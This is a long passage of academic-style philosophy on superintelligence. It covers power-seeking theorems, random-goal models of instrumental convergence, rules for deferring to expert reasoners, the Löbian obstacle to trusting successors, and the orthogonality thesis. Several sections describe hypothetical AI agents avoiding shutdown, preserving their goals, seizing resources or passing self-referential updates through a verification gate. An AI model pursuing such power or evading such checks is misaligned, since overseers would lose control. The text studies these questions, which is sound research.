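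A rational agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help achieve the agent's goals. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many of his goals, but he isn't going to try to become one, because it would take time that he values more than the money and he would probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a similar example. He could use more money, yet he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. And if all Sia wants is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, it would be irrational for her to acquire the world's resources first, because that would delay the milk.

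So a modeller who knows that something would be useful to an agent also has to know what the agent would give up to get it. People often reply that a superintelligence would have to sacrifice much less than we do to get resources. Gallow objects that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so we can't know that the sacrifice is small without knowing something about its desires. This is only half right, because a more capable agent usually needs less time and material to do the same job, whatever it wants. But we can't tell how much it minds using the time and material it still needs.

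Thorstad adds that it matters how far an agent will go. Most people pursue money to some extent, few rob banks to get it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Someone who predicts that AI will disempower humanity has to argue for that extreme case, not just show that agents will usually want a bit more power than they have.

### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of the informal argument into theorems. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, gets a reward that depends on its current state, and always acts optimally, meaning that no other way of acting would earn it more reward. They ask what such an agent would do under most ways of assigning rewards to states.

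Suppose the agent can either switch itself off permanently or enter a room with two places where it can stay forever. It cares only about its long-run average reward. The three possible outcomes (being off, or staying in either place) are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order, so there are six ways to assign the rewards. Being off is optimal in two of them, and staying on is optimal in the other four. If the room had a thousand places and every outcome had a different reward, staying on would be optimal in 1,000 out of every 1,001 assignments.

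To define "most" in their theorems, they start with any reward function, consider all the ways of shuffling its rewards among the states, and count how many of them favour each action. Under certain conditions, an action that leads to a copy of everything another leads to, and perhaps more, is favoured by at least as many of them. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck with a single "game over" screen, while one who survives can still reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to die immediately, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

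They define the *power* of a position, roughly, as the average reward an optimal agent could get from then on, averaged over the reward functions it might have. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can only stay switched off has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between $n$ places and stay there has a power of

$$\frac{n}{n+1},$$

because that is the average value of the highest of $n$ such numbers. Two places give 2/3, and nine give 9/10.

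Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even superhuman AIs are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that most real tasks don't let an agent see everything. They still expected their main conclusions to hold more widely. *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) covers some agents that aren't optimal, and later work covers agents that learn their own goals, according to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but didn't prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

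Thorstad shows that the theorem's result depends on how states are counted. Suppose we replace the off switch with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which might suggest that we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would see that the ways of counting sheep are much alike, and wouldn't care how many there were. But then it's unclear why it should matter that being switched off is only one state.

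A defender could answer that the things an agent might do in the world really do differ from one another, unlike the ways of counting sheep. I think that's correct, but it relies on a view about which differences agents are likely to care about, and the count was supposed to work without one.

Even if we count correctly, we may learn little about a particular agent. Thorstad imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to shuffle these values, and in 18 of them the best option is a crime. That doesn't make him likely to commit one, because he didn't get his values by shuffling.

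Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. To apply their count to a particular AI, a modeller would have to know how people trained it and how much that training resembled shuffling.

### Sampling desires at random

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that Sia's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He assumes that we expect her to like every possible world equally, and that she is as likely to like a world more than expected as to like it less by the same amount. He also assumes that learning how much she likes one world tells us nothing about how much she likes another. Sia can care about how an outcome comes about, so calculating a trillion digits of pi after wiping out humanity is a different outcome from calculating them without harming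 anyone, and she may prefer either.

On these assumptions, if Sia makes a one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one act is to seize the world's resources and the other is to leave them alone.

If her desires also follow a normal distribution, then with three or more acts she's somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts each have only one possible result, and a third could lead to so many different worlds that its expected utility is almost exactly average whatever she wants. The third act is best only if she likes both of the other acts' results less than average. The chance of that is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=25\%$, which leaves 37.5% for each of the others. Gallow proves that with $n$ acts, she has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of choosing any given one, which is also 25% when there are three.

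He finds that Sia will tend to keep her options open as well. Suppose she can take today's prize or wait for a different one tomorrow, and there are ten prizes in all. If she cares only about which prize she gets, there is a 10% chance that today's is her favorite, so there is a 90% chance that she'll wait.

Sia will also tend to preserve her desires in many situations. Suppose she can choose between prizes *a* and *b* with her present desires, or change her desires so that she'll choose *a*. She might care whether her desires change, so there are three possible results, each equally likely to be her favourite: keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, or changing them and getting *a*. Two of the three involve keeping her desires, so she keeps them with probability 2/3. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental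 rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. But Gallow assumes that Sia does whatever she expects will best satisfy her present desires, so his result would still hold for agents like her.

He finds no general tendency to acquire resources, improve technology or even stay alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her but gives her the same choice again if she survives. Many possible plans begin with roulette, and only one begins with the safe option. If her desires are random and she sticks to whichever plan she likes best, she'll probably play.

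Even where there is a tendency, it may not make any particular act likely. Gallow notes that when people pick a number between one and a billion, they're more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either.

These results are a useful check on the claim that convergence follows from ignorance alone. But they depend heavily on the assumption that how much Sia likes one world is no evidence of how much she likes another. If she wants digits of pi, and we learn that she likes a world with a trillion of them, we can infer that she'd probably like one with two trillion. An agent with random desires would almost never have a goal that simple. It would have a separate, unrelated preference about every detail of the universe. Bostrom's argument is more persuasive for agents whose goals we could describe in a sentence, and Gallow's results don't show that it fails for those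 agents.

### More power, by several measures

The philosopher Christian Tarsney also starts from random goals in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, but his conclusion is more favourable to instrumental convergence. His agent maximises expected utility and cares only about final outcomes, which it may be able to reach by more than one route. He assumes that every way of shuffling its utilities among the outcomes is equally likely, that we can't rule out any set of utilities in advance, and that the agent doesn't value all outcomes equally. Roughly, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes.

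If one position lets the agent do everything it could do in another and more besides, a random agent is more likely to choose it, because the agent can't lose by doing so and may gain. Survival is roughly such a position, since an agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and get about the same outcome as if it had died. So is having free information, which the agent can always ignore. Gallow gets a different result for a single choice between two acts because he treats doing nothing and being dead as different outcomes, and Sia might happen to prefer being dead.

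Tarsney has a stronger result for a position that extends the agent's range in every direction. Suppose the best the agent could do in the weaker position is a 50% chance of its favourite outcome. In the stronger position it can improve on that gamble by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. So it will choose the stronger position whatever its goal is.

This prediction applies to a particular agent as well as to an average over possible goals. It rarely applies exactly, because most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Gaining money or energy probably comes closest to fitting it, since an agent can use them for many things. The prediction could also fail for an agent that dislikes power for its own sake, because that agent doesn't care only about outcomes.

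When each position offers something the other lacks, we may be unable to say which one a random agent would choose. In a version of Tarsney's example with four possible outcomes, the agent can either rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving the others at one-sixth each. The table shows the agent's expected utility if good outcomes are worth 1 and bad ones are worth 0.

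| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Makes one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes are good) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome is good) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent the one disaster, while an agent that is hard to please wants the power to bring about its one success. Tarsney proves that, because of cases like this, we cannot rank all possible positions by power in a way that predicts which of any two a random agent is more likely to choose.

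An agent that seeks power also doesn't always take it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would agree to any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents have reason to compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another.

Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of getting near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents that maximise expected utility would be tempted to seek such power, unless they already expected to get most of what they wanted or the attempt would require them to give up too much. If future AIs live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power and seeking more power is risky, we may be able to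 predict rather little about what they'll do from the fact that power is useful.

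## What should we think a better reasoner would conclude?

A modeller who can't tell what a superior agent wants can still ask what it would believe. If he trusts its judgement, he should already believe, roughly, whatever he expects it to believe on average. This limits what he can predict it will believe, even though he couldn't know all its opinions without being as well informed as it is.

### Errors nobody can predict

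Arbital calls an agent *epistemically efficient*, relative to a person and within a domain, if that person can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. For example, a superintelligence estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star would be efficient relative to us. It would know that hydrogen atoms are very light, so their lightness gives us no reason to expect its estimate to be too low.

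A busy stock market is the closest thing to such an agent that people have experience of. Its prices are often wrong, and sometimes they crash. But if your uncle boasts that he can reliably tell which large American companies' shares will rise by 10% next month, you should doubt him. If he makes steady money by selling options, Arbital suggests suspecting that they will one day cause a loss that wipes out his gains.

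Only the average change has to be unpredictable. Suppose a share has a 60% chance of rising by £2 tomorrow and a 40% chance of falling by £3. You know it will probably rise, but the average change is $0.6\times 2-0.4\times 3=0$, so you can't expect to profit by buying it.

Markets get this property from their traders. When traders notice that a share is too cheap, they buy it, which pushes the price up until the error is gone. Errors last longer where nobody can profit from correcting them. For example, a house can stay overpriced for years because it's hard to bet against a single house.

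A lone reasoner has no traders to correct it, so it has to find its own errors. A commenter on Arbital's entry argues that a superintelligence would find them, because it wouldn't keep a bias it knew about and would be better than humans at predicting its own mistakes. The second assumption is weaker, because people can predict that Stockfish will misjudge certain drawn positions.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected on the same page that very few arguments about superintelligence need epistemic efficiency, and that most need only a machine smarter than people in some ways. The reply granted that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires. But a modeller who wants to adopt a machine's opinions does need to assume something like efficiency, at least for the questions he is asking.

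### A rule for deferring

Suppose you think somebody is a better judge than you of whether there was ever life on Mars. Philosophers call such a person an *expert*, and call a degree of belief a *credence*. The simplest rule for deferring is that if you learn that the expert's credence in a claim $A$ is $x$, yours should become $x$ as well. If $P$ stands for your credences and $E$ for the expert's credence in $A$,

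$$P(A\mid E=x)=x.$$

The rule also constrains you before you have heard from the expert. Your present credence has to be the average of the credences you would have after each answer she might give, weighted by how likely you think each answer is:

$$P(A)=\sum_x P(E=x)\,P(A\mid E=x)=\sum_x P(E=x)\,x.$$

The last sum is your expectation of the expert's credence, so under this rule your current credence must equal that expectation.

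Say you're 30% confident that there was life on Mars. You might think there's a 1/4 chance that the expert is 90% confident and a 3/4 chance that she is 10% confident. These fit together, because

$$\tfrac14\times 0.9+\tfrac34\times 0.1=0.3.$$

You're certain that she disagrees with you, and you think she is probably more sceptical. But the small chance that her credence is much higher than yours exactly balances the large chance that it is a little lower. If you thought her two possible answers were equally likely, their average would be 0.5, and you should raise your own credence to 0.5 before she answers.

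Anyone who is sure that "a superintelligence would realise that X", and who trusts the superintelligence, should already be sure of X. So they can't use the imagined superintelligence as extra support for X. Their guess about its opinion came from evidence they already had, whereas a real expert's answer would be new evidence.

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule of this form, the *reflection principle*, in which the expert is your own future self. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the idea with a murder mystery. If you know you will see evidence tomorrow that convinces you Miss Scarlet did it, you already believe today that she did it.

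The principle makes sense for a future self who has learned more and can still think straight. But if you expect to feel fit to drive after a bottle of wine, that's no reason to think you will be. Likewise, you can't use the rule for experts to work out who the experts are.

### Experts who know less, or doubt themselves

A better reasoner may lack some of your evidence. If you have read a new report about a Martian rock and the expert hasn't, you should adopt the credence she would have if she had read it too, rather than her current one.

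The expert may also lack knowledge of her own reliability. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call an expert *modest* if she is less than certain that her opinions are the ones to defer to. The simple rule fails for modest experts. Suppose she is only 70% sure that hers are the right opinions to follow. If you assume that they are, you are 100% sure of it under that assumption. But the simple rule then requires you to adopt all her opinions, including her 70% confidence, and you can't be both 70% and 100% sure of the same thing.

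Ned Hall, David Lewis and Adam Elga have defended a repair that Dorst and colleagues call New Reflection. When you suppose that the better reasoner's opinions are the ones to follow, you suppose something she doesn't know, so you should adopt the opinions she would have if she learned it. She would then also be 100% sure of it, which removes the conflict.

Dorst and colleagues agree that anyone who defers to a modest expert must satisfy this revised rule, but they show that someone can satisfy it without deferring at all. In a made-up story with their numbers, a painting is either genuine or forged, and you give each a 50% chance. You know that if it's genuine, Nadia will be only 20% confident that it is, and if it's forged, she'll be 80% confident that it's genuine. If you and Nadia learned that 20% was the right response to the evidence, you would both conclude that the painting was genuine,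 so the revised rule is satisfied. But Nadia always favours the wrong answer, so if you let her place a £1 bet for you at even odds, you are certain to lose it, whereas if you guess, you'll break even on average.

Your credence equals the one you expect Nadia to have, because $0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 0.8=0.5$. Your credence can therefore match the one you expect someone to have even if you should never listen to that person.

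It can also fail for someone you should trust. Suppose that Olga will be 90% confident that the painting is genuine if it is, and 20% confident if it's forged. You would gladly let her bet for you, since she'll always pick the right side. But the credence you expect her to have is $0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.2=0.55$, and yours is 0.5. You can predict that she'll be five points too confident on average, so she isn't epistemically efficient relative to you. You should still prefer her judgement to your own. (If you hear that Olga is 90% confident, you can be certain the painting is genuine. She can't reason in the same way because she isn't sure that 90% is the right response to what she has seen.)

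Dorst and colleagues therefore suggest that to defer to someone is to prefer that they make any decision for you, using your values and their credences. They prove that this is equivalent to a rule they call Total Trust. Under this rule, if you learn that the expert's estimate of something is *at least* some number, your own estimate should be at least that number too. Olga passes this test, but Nadia fails because on hearing that she is at least 80% confident, you should conclude that the painting is a forgery. The rule is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours by every reasonable measure.

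Total Trust still limits what a modeller can expect a better reasoner to conclude. If your credence in $A$ must be at least $t$ whenever the expert's is, then

$$P(A)\ge t\cdot P(E\ge t),\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(E\ge t)\le \frac{P(A)}{t}.$$

If you think there is a 10% chance that there was life on Mars, and you trust a superintelligence on this question, you can give at most about an 11% chance that it would be at least 90% sure there was. To give a higher chance, you have to raise your own credence or admit that you don't trust the superintelligence on this question.

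Trust can be limited to certain questions. *Local Trust*, an online essay, points out that you should probably use the Weather Service's forecasts to decide whether to take an umbrella. If the Service began to forecast Nvidia's share price ten years ahead, you should probably ignore those forecasts.

### Approving a successor

Deciding whether to let a better reasoner act is harder than deciding whether to believe it, because you may have to decide before hearing its opinions. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, had to approve it based on how it searched, without knowing which moves it would play. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* uses the term for reasoning about a mind whose exact choices you can't predict, especially one much like your own.

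You do something similar when you plan a trip. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, observes that you might plan your driving route through a new city but not your steps. You trust your future self to work those out. A chess player who decides to think for another minute also trusts that she will spend it trying to win, though she can't know what she will think.

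A self-improving machine would face this problem each time it rewrote its own program or built a successor. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that the copying argument rules out checking what the successor would do in every situation. They contrast a military drone, which engineers might be able to prove obeys certain rules of engagement, with an artificial general that must run a whole war and come up with strategies nobody foresaw.

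The parent therefore has to reason about *all* the successor's possible actions at once. In logic, words such as "every" and "some" are *quantifiers*, and Arbital's rule is that the successor's actions should appear only inside them. For example, the parent may use the premise

> For every action $b$, if the successor takes $b$, then $b$ is safe.

An agent reasoning about its successor can't use the premise "the successor will take action 17", because it doesn't know that. It also can't assume exactly what the successor will see or think. An engineer who proves that a chess program never makes an illegal move reasons the same way, without knowing which moves the program will make.

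### Löb's theorem

It is harder to prove that every action will be *safe* when the successor decides what is safe by its own reasoning. Imagine a parent that acts only when it has proved, in some formal system $T$, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system but can find much longer proofs. The obvious argument for building it is:

1. The successor will take an action only if $T$ proves that the action is safe.
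2. Whatever $T$ proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The parent can't prove the second step in $T$ because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $\Box s$ mean "$T$ proves $s$". Löb's theorem is that if $T$ proves $\Box s\to s$ (if $s$ is provable, then it's true), then $T$ already proves $s$. This holds for any system with enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs.

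Now let $s$ be "burning down the laboratory is safe". To trust its successor by this argument, the parent would have to prove that *if* $T$ proves burning down the laboratory is safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, the parent could then prove that burning down the laboratory is safe. The same reasoning applies to every other action, so a parent that could trust its successor in this way could prove every action safe.

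The theorem's proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself and amounts to "if $T$ proves $L$, then $s$". Logicians have known how to construct such sentences since Kurt Gödel's work in the 1930s.

1. Suppose $T$ proves $L$. Then $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $L$, then $s$". It can also prove that it proves $L$, so it proves $s$. $T$ can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves $\Box L\to\Box s$.
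2. By assumption $T$ proves $\Box s\to s$. So it proves $\Box L\to s$.
3. But $\Box L\to s$ is just what $L$ amounts to, so $T$ proves $L$.
4. $T$ can therefore prove $\Box L$, and with step 2 it proves $s$.

People call this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*. A parent can avoid it by building a successor that uses a weaker system, one that $T$ can prove is reliable. But that successor would need an even weaker system for its own successor, and so on, which makes this a bad way to build ever better reasoners. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two other constructions. Each gives an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can prove that it's right to activate the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power.

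An agent that trusts its successors without any proof can also go wrong. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. If it trusts that tomorrow's self will press the button, it has no need to press it today. Tomorrow's self reasons in the same way, and so the agent never presses the button. *Embedded Agency* calls this the procrastination paradox and says that a successful theory of Vingean reflection must avoid both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle. The results it describes covered only limited kinds of agent, such as ones that aim for a good-enough outcome rather than the best one.

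The obstacle extends beyond machines that act on proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent once the agents can form sentences about their own beliefs. It proposes two logics to replace them.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit on checking in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They imagine an automatic gate that examines each proposed update to an AI and always returns a verdict. Someone can write an update that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. No such gate, however intelligent, can therefore approve all real improvements and nothing else, and a gate that makes random choices can't do so reliably either.

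A cautious gate can still avoid ever approving a bad update, if only by rejecting everything. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can work perfectly if it has a limited number of candidates and judges them by a test of fixed length, because it can run the test on all of them. But the gate is then only as good as the test, and they construct a series of updates that each raise the test score and make the AI worse.

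### A market in mathematics

Ordinary probability theory can describe a reasoner who has seen more of the world than you have, but not one who has the same facts and has thought about them for longer. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this is true, it follows from arithmetic, and under the laws of probability you can't be less sure of a consequence than of what it follows from. So you would have to be as sure of the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation.

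Their solution, *logical induction*, uses a market. For each mathematical sentence, a reasoner sets the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it's false. A price of 50 cents means a credence of 50%. Each day a slow process proves a few more theorems, and imaginary traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trading strategy makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This is a version of the efficient market that Arbital compares to a superintelligence, since a trader who could keep predicting which way the prices were wrong would get rich.

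Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this condition. It simulates the traders and sets prices they can't exploit. If there is no quick way to predict distant digits of π, it learns to give each claim of the form "the $n$th digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. It also learns many patterns among true statements long before it can prove the individual cases. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that an agent could use logical induction to estimate whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate with it, before it has a proof either way.

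A logical inductor also obeys a version of the rule for deferring to one's future self. Let $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ be its credence on day $n$ in the $n$th of a series of sentences, and let $f(n)$ be some later day. Then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)\approx\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\big],$$

where the right-hand side is the credence it now expects to have on the later day, and the difference between the two sides shrinks to nothing as $n$ grows. It may be sure that it will change its mind, but it can't predict the average direction, even when all that happens in between is more thinking.

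As with Nadia, this equation isn't enough for trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, notes that a reasoner with a credence of 50% could satisfy it and still distrust its future beliefs, for instance by expecting to end up certain of whichever answer is wrong. So Garrabrant and colleagues also proved, very roughly, that a logical inductor's credence in a sentence, given that the inductor will later be more than 95% confident in that sentence, is at least 95%. This is close to Total Trust, with the reasoner's later self as the expert.

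Sentences about the inductor's own beliefs don't undermine its trust in its future self. One example is "on day $n$, the price of this sentence will be below 80 cents". If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy, and if it were clearly above, the sentence would be false and they would sell. The price therefore settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. The inductor's trust allows for such cases because it can still expect to judge a paradoxical sentence better now than its future self will.

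The theory has large gaps, which Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. The algorithm is far too inefficient to use. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is, so on any given day a logical inductor may be badly wrong about any given sentence. It also only forms beliefs and doesn't decide what to do, or even what to think about next. The guarantee that it trusts its later self depends on both running the same algorithm, so it doesn't extend to a person wondering what an unfamiliar superintelligence would conclude.

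### Trusting successors without proof

More recent work has tried to extend this kind of trust to agents that act. An agent *tiles* if it would build successors that share its important properties. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. But Armstrong didn't show that any probabilistic agent would tile, and Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the same difficulties had carried over to early attempts at probabilistic logic.

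Demski and colleagues give some conditions under which an agent never strictly prefers rewriting itself to the best it can do without rewriting. Their agents maximise expected utility and are *updateless*, meaning that they choose in advance what to do in every situation instead of deciding afresh after each observation.

One of the conditions is logical omniscience, which removes most of the difficulty. *Embedded Agency* had pointed out that a logically omniscient agent who knows its future self will act rationally can work out what that self will do, so it doesn't need to trust a mind it can't predict.

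*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* removes this condition by letting the agent make mistakes, as long as its average error shrinks to zero as it learns. That is much closer to the original problem. But the agent can still make an occasional large mistake while its average error shrinks to zero, and one bad rewrite might ruin everything that comes after it. The result also needs an assumption about how the agent's choices in different situations are related, unless the agent settles for less than the best possible outcome or commits itself to exploring.

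Other researchers no longer require complete assurance. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only that an AI approximately trust its successor over a limited period. That may be the strongest assurance anyone can get, but somebody then has to decide what happens when the period ends.

Demski hopes the same mathematics will help explain when people can justifiably trust AI systems, and his page for the research programme MATS mentions "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another. In the tiling results, parent and successor judge outcomes by the same utility function, so the parent only has to worry about whether the successor will reason well. Someone who hands a decision to a superintelligence is at a disadvantage because they also have to know what goals it is pursuing.

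## Would a superior reasoner reject a foolish or immoral goal?

Many people think a superintelligence wouldn't keep a bad goal for long. They argue that a machine clever enough to turn the Earth into paperclips would surely notice that doing so is absurd, or at least wrong. This is another version of "it would not be that stupid", applied to the agent's goal, which the superior-agent argument takes as given.

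There is some evidence that intelligence and decency go together in people. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the 20th century supported the Nazis. But many of those scientists, including Einstein, were Jewish and didn't need any special insight to oppose Hitler. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* also lists counterexamples, such as the physicist Philipp Lenard, a committed Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological-weapons experiments on prisoners. Even if clever people tend to be kinder, they start with human motives such as sympathy, which a machine may lack.

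### What the inference needs

To get from "it is intelligent" to "it would give up this goal", one needs three premises:

1. There are truths about what is worth pursuing, whatever anyone happens to want.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. An agent that discovers them will act on them.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true, but accepts that if it were, we could expect a paperclip maximiser to give up paperclips. The young Yudkowsky relied on something very similar in 1998.

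*Moral realism* is the view that there are objective moral truths, and *moral internalism* is the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If these opinions were unrelated, about 27% would favour both ($0.65\times 0.41\approx 0.27$). Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

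Even if internalism is true, a superior reasoner may not reject an immoral goal. The usual counterexample to internalism is the *amoralist*, who might be an excellent professor of moral philosophy and not care at all about acting well. Internalists typically reply that such a person only uses moral words and isn't making moral judgements. Dung points out that they can say the same about a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. The machine would lack genuine moral knowledge, but this needn't make it any worse at building factories. So internalists who want to reassure us also have to show that great intelligence brings the kind of moral judgement that motivates.

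Even a machine that acted morally might act against our interests. If morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible, the machine might replace us with something that produces more pleasure per kilogram than a human brain. Häggström recalls that Bostrom considered this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014) and suggested a compromise in which the machine would convert almost the whole accessible universe but leave us the Milky Way.

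A machine might also treat us well because it benefits from doing so, even if it doesn't care about moral truth. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider this and other ways intelligence might lead to kindness, and argue that they are inadequate or unlikely to work unless people deliberately design for them. For instance, cooperation benefits the machine only while we can offer it something or threaten it.

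### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This directly opposes the inference that a superior reasoner would reject a foolish or immoral goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Someone who can work out how to keep a city supplied with food can use much the same knowledge to work out how to starve it.

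The thesis draws support from the 18th-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If you believe there is tea in the kitchen, you'll fetch some only if you want tea or something it would help you get. If Hume was right, discovering a moral truth wouldn't change what a machine does unless that truth was relevant to something it already wanted.

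The thesis could still be true if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves. A machine could have another desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or it could be extremely intelligent without ever forming them. Its design could even be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to our beliefs and desires. Bostrom adds that an agent might need some special faculty to appreciate moral facts fully, and that a brilliant planner could lack it. Philosophers might refuse to call such a machine rational, but it would be just as dangerous.

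If intelligence just means skill at achieving goals, it's not surprising that it doesn't determine the goals. Armstrong makes the more interesting claim that someone could build a machine with that skill and a terrible goal, and he argues for it without taking a side on moral realism. He excludes goals too complicated for an agent to use, and goals about the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupider.

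His best argument involves an *oracle*, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of different actions:

1. Suppose that people can build an oracle.
2. They connect it to a machine of human-level intelligence that wants only paperclips.
3. This machine asks the oracle how many paperclips each plan would produce, and follows the plan with the highest number.
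4. Together, the two machines are a superintelligence that wants only paperclips.

The oracle might know that the chosen plan is deeply immoral, but the machine that makes the choice compares only numbers of paperclips, so the immorality doesn't affect its choice. Any superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own plans, so someone who resists the argument by denying that anyone can build an oracle would have to explain why this ability works only in a mind with good motives.

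Armstrong also argues that for all superintelligences to converge on a few goals, they would have to do so even when their makers knew about the convergence and did everything they could to prevent it. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

All this supports only the claim that such machines are possible. The machines people build might still usually have good goals. Armstrong says the thesis is mainly a warning to designers not to assume that an intelligent machine will have good goals.

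The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that intelligence and moral sensitivity might develop together. According to Dung, Railton thinks learning to respond to what matters morally and learning to respond to other features of the world may depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. Dung answers that a machine could understand morality without caring about it, and he cites psychopaths as possible human examples. Both uses of the evidence could be fair, since a psychopath might understand morality somewhat less well than other people and care about it far less.

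Dung also appeals to reinforcement learning, in which programmers train a system by rewarding some results. They can train a system to get very good at earning almost any reward, however silly. For example, some systems have learned to go round in circles in a video game because this kept earning them points. But a game requires much less understanding of people than most real-world work, and Dung leaves open whether such a wide variety of rewards could also produce a superintelligence.

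### Looking beyond the board

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) think that the standard argument for AI danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape our control is about *general* intelligence, like a human's but greater, while the claim that intelligence can go with any goal is about *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at achieving a goal the agent already has.

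A chess program that knows about nothing except the board is harmless, however well it plays. It becomes dangerous when it can reason about the world outside the game and notice, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. But people who can reason about the world outside a game can also ask whether winning matters. An adult playing a small child may decide to lose. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program that supposedly can think that it should kill all humans to improve its chances, but can't think that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They ask why a program capable of the first thought would be incapable of the second.

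Häggström replies that the program could consider the second thought too. It would need a standard for deciding whether another goal was better, and while it is deciding, that standard is still the number of games it expects to win. So it would normally keep its goal, like the machine that wanted park benches. It might also take bribery seriously and ignore honour, since bribery could help it win.

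By the same standard, an agent should sometimes change its goal. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that cares about ecosystems, has captured a paperclip maximiser and can read its code. It offers to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if the maximiser adopts the machine's goal. Otherwise it will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds. The maximiser accepts because this gets it more paperclips.

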